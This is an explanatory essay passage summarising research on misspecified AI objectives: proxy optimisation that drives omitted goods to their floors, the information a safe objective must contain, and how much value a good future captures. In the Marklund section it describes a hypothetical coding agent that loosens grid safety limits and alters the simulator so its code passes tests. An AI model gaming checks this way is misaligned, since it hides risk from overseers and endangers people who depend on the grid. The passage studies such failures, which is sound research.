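Small errors in a reward can also be ruinous when they accumulate. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a case where the proxy slightly rewards something useful only as a means. In a hospital version, each transplant is worth 100 points and requires a special theatre that takes 49 days to prepare. A program that performs a transplant whenever the theatre is ready earns about 2 points a day. If the proxy also gives 5 points for each day the theatre stands ready, the program scores higher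 by never operating and collecting this small bonus every day.

### What optimisation does to an omitted good

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study the general case of an objective that omits some of what a person cares about. In their model, the person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes, and each has a floor below which it cannot fall. The machine's objective is a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world to push this proxy towards its maximum.

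Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the machine could cut it a little more and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This needn't be a disaster, since the floor may be tolerable.

The main theorem concerns full optimisation of any fixed proxy that omits something. For any level of true value u, however low, this optimisation will eventually bring the true value down to u or below if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This result holds exactly when, for every u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact. Loosely, that means that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

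The proof starts with the feasible states worth at least u. By compactness, one of them has the highest proxy score among them. From that state, the machine can cut the omitted attribute slightly and raise one that the proxy counts. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state worth at least u, so a machine that approaches the highest possible proxy score must end up in a state worth less than u.

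The condition fails if goods can replace each other without limit. If the hospital's true value were x + y instead of √(x·y), a program that ignored aftercare would lose nothing by moving money from aftercare to operations. The condition is more plausible when each extra unit of a good adds less value or takes more resources than the last.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content online. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two scores at 7, so the four scores total 16, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the system raises these two equally at the expense of the others, the total rises to 20, when all four scores are 5. It then falls to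 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and the others reach their minimum of 0. An early rise in the total is therefore poor evidence that a proxy is safe to keep optimising.

The paper's NeurIPS meta-review was broadly positive but noted concerns about whether the results apply to current real-world settings and whether the conditions were clear enough. The theorem assumes that nobody stops the machine or corrects the proxy, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show what changes when people can.

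In their interactive model, the person regularly gives the machine a new proxy made up of the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. Each round improves the true value if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough between updates. In the recommendation example, the person would start with revenue and engagement and stop when all four scores were equal. Another solution is to make the machine leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain, but this is hard to do when nobody has listed those attributes.

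### How much a safe objective has to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a proxy must contain to be safe. The designer fixes the proxy first. The agent then learns everything about its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score. The objective is "consequentialist" in that it scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.

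In one model, performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is the best result from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's values. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained controller would fall over and lie there. The lower baseline is the best result from a fully informed agent that maximises an objective unrelated to the designer's. Such an agent might rearrange the world beyond recognition. An objective can therefore count as safe in this model without being close to the best.

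The definition explains why Marklund and colleagues attribute the risk to competence. In their example, a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid is rewarded for preventing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout, but an incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted. The large gap between the baselines is a premise of the argument, though, and they support it with informal examples.

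Their first theorem gives a minimum for the information about the true objective that a safe proxy must contain:

bits ≥ (1/a)·[t·log₂(t/v) + (1 − t)·log₂((1 − t)/(1 − v))]

Here t is the safety threshold, and v is the lower baseline plus half the standard deviation of the results there. The quantity a is the chance that a fully informed agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the possible environments, for the outcome where this average is highest. The part in square brackets grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/a is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer has to identify, because the agent may be unable to reach the first ones.

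If t is 0.5, v is 0.01 and a is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or the answers to that many yes-or-no questions. If v is one in a million and a is one in a billion, it needs about 9 billion bits. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger amounts for the coding agent, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. The claim that the requirement is prohibitive depends on their estimates, which don't come from the theorem.

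How wrong an acceptable objective can be also depends on how far values generalise. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. A designer who didn't want patients to die would have to say so separately for every outcome in which a patient died. Marklund and colleagues partly relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into known groups whose members all have the same reward. The agent then only has to reach some member of a safe group, so *a* can be larger.

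They argue that this would help little if the outcomes in each group were all attainable in the same environments. But a broad group, such as "the theatres stay closed", might be attainable in almost every environment. Then a would be close to 1, and the minimum in the first calculation would fall from 2.3 million bits to about 2.3. The theorem would then give almost no information about how hard it is to specify a safe objective.

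### Limiting the agent's capability

Marklund and colleagues conclude that with a fixed consequentialist objective, avoiding catastrophe requires limiting the agent's capability. This conclusion depends on the assumptions of the first theorem. They also prove that a limited agent can be useful. Here the limit keeps the agent's choices close to the best uninformed policies, much as a quantilizer stays close to a trusted policy. For any limit on how much information a proxy may contain, however small, some proxy within that limit does better than the uninformed policies when optimised to some degree. The proof requires only that the uninformed policies sometimes differ in quality, and that there are finitely many policies and outcomes.

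The result requires only a mild condition, but it is weak. The improvement could be tiny, and the result provides no method for finding the right proxy or the right limit. The theory covers only objectives fixed in advance, so it doesn't rule out a more capable agent whose objective people keep correcting. Marklund and colleagues add that systems which stop learning before deployment are not explicitly optimising an objective once deployed, so when those systems are safe remains an open question.

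### How much of the possible value a good future captures

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that a future could avoid catastrophe, and even be wonderful, yet miss nearly all the value it could have had. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as an equal chance of each. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5 and "near-best" if it is worth more than 0.9.

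"No Easy Eutopia" examines how likely a mostly great future would be if people made no more serious effort than they do today to bring about the best one. One candidate is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people with no war and very little suffering. But even this world could contain a grave error unnoticed by its inhabitants. It might treat conscious digital beings as property, or give them so many votes that human values disappeared. Its population might also be far too small, depending on which view of population ethics is correct.

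Modeling a future's value as the product of several factors shows how one flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent future. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors has an average score of 0.78, but the product is only 0.02. With five independent factors, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, one future in a thousand is worth at least 0.48, and a future that beats three quarters of the others can be worth as little as 0.034.

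The problem is probably smaller than the model implies if the factors are related, since a society that handles one moral question well may be better at others. Using the sixth root of the product would also raise the value of the six-factor future from 0.02 to 0.53. Because the scale measures value by gambles, choosing between these formulas means deciding how much risk of extinction a better future would justify.

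### Bounded and unbounded values

Moorhouse and MacAskill then ask which moral views would count a wide range of futures as mostly great. On some views, value has no limit and grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well. Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, so on such a view an ideal society that fills only our own galaxy achieves about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Using all the galaxies wouldn't be enough for a mostly great future either, because Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses of resources to be far more valuable than nearly all others.

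These views have the awkward implication that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. This is one reason to think that value has an upper limit. But if the limit applies to the whole universe, it makes little practical difference. The universe is probably so large that humanity can affect only a tiny part of its total value, and a bounded value function is almost linear over such a small range.

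A limit on the difference that humanity makes can change the answer, depending on how good and bad things combine. Suppose n star systems' worth of good things has a value of n/(n + 1), so one star system's worth gets halfway to the limit of 1, and n star systems' worth of bad things has a value of −n/(n + 1). A civilisation fills 10²² star systems, but one star system's worth of what it produces is bad.

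separate totals: 10²²/(10²² + 1) − 1/2 ≈ 0.5
one combined total: (10²² − 1)/10²² ≈ 1

With separate totals, the civilisation loses half its value because of one part in 10²², so a near-best future has to be almost free of anything bad. With a combined total, a future can contain many bad things and still be near-best. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that the combined view is probably tolerant but consider it implausible. On this view, if good and bad things across millions of galaxies cancelled out exactly, adding one utopian star system would raise the value of the future from 0, the same as extinction, to 0.5.

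Under uncertainty between these views, whether common-sense utopia counts as mostly great depends on how their values are compared. Suppose it is worth 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views. If we give the views equal credence and treat the gap between extinction and the best future as equally important on all three, it averages 0.53, which makes it mostly great. The methods of comparison that Moorhouse and MacAskill find most plausible make that gap larger on the unbounded view, which gives that view more influence and lowers the average.

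Their framework also assumes that any two uncertain futures can be ranked, which they acknowledge is a substantial assumption. If many futures are incomparable, it may be impossible to express each one's value as a single fraction of the best future's value. A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary of the essay, noted that people don't currently agree on what "best" means, although more careful thought might change that. A narrow target can still be a likely outcome, because people may aim for it. Few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers design them to fly.

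In a *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse concedes that measuring futures as fractions of the best can make good ones sound barren. A future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best could still be far better than the present. Designers who only want to improve on the present could therefore accept many objectives that someone seeking the best future would reject.

The stricter standard matters most if early choices become permanent. MacAskill suggests aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. An objective could be wrong about many things and still help bring this about, as long as people could correct it before its mistakes became irreversible.
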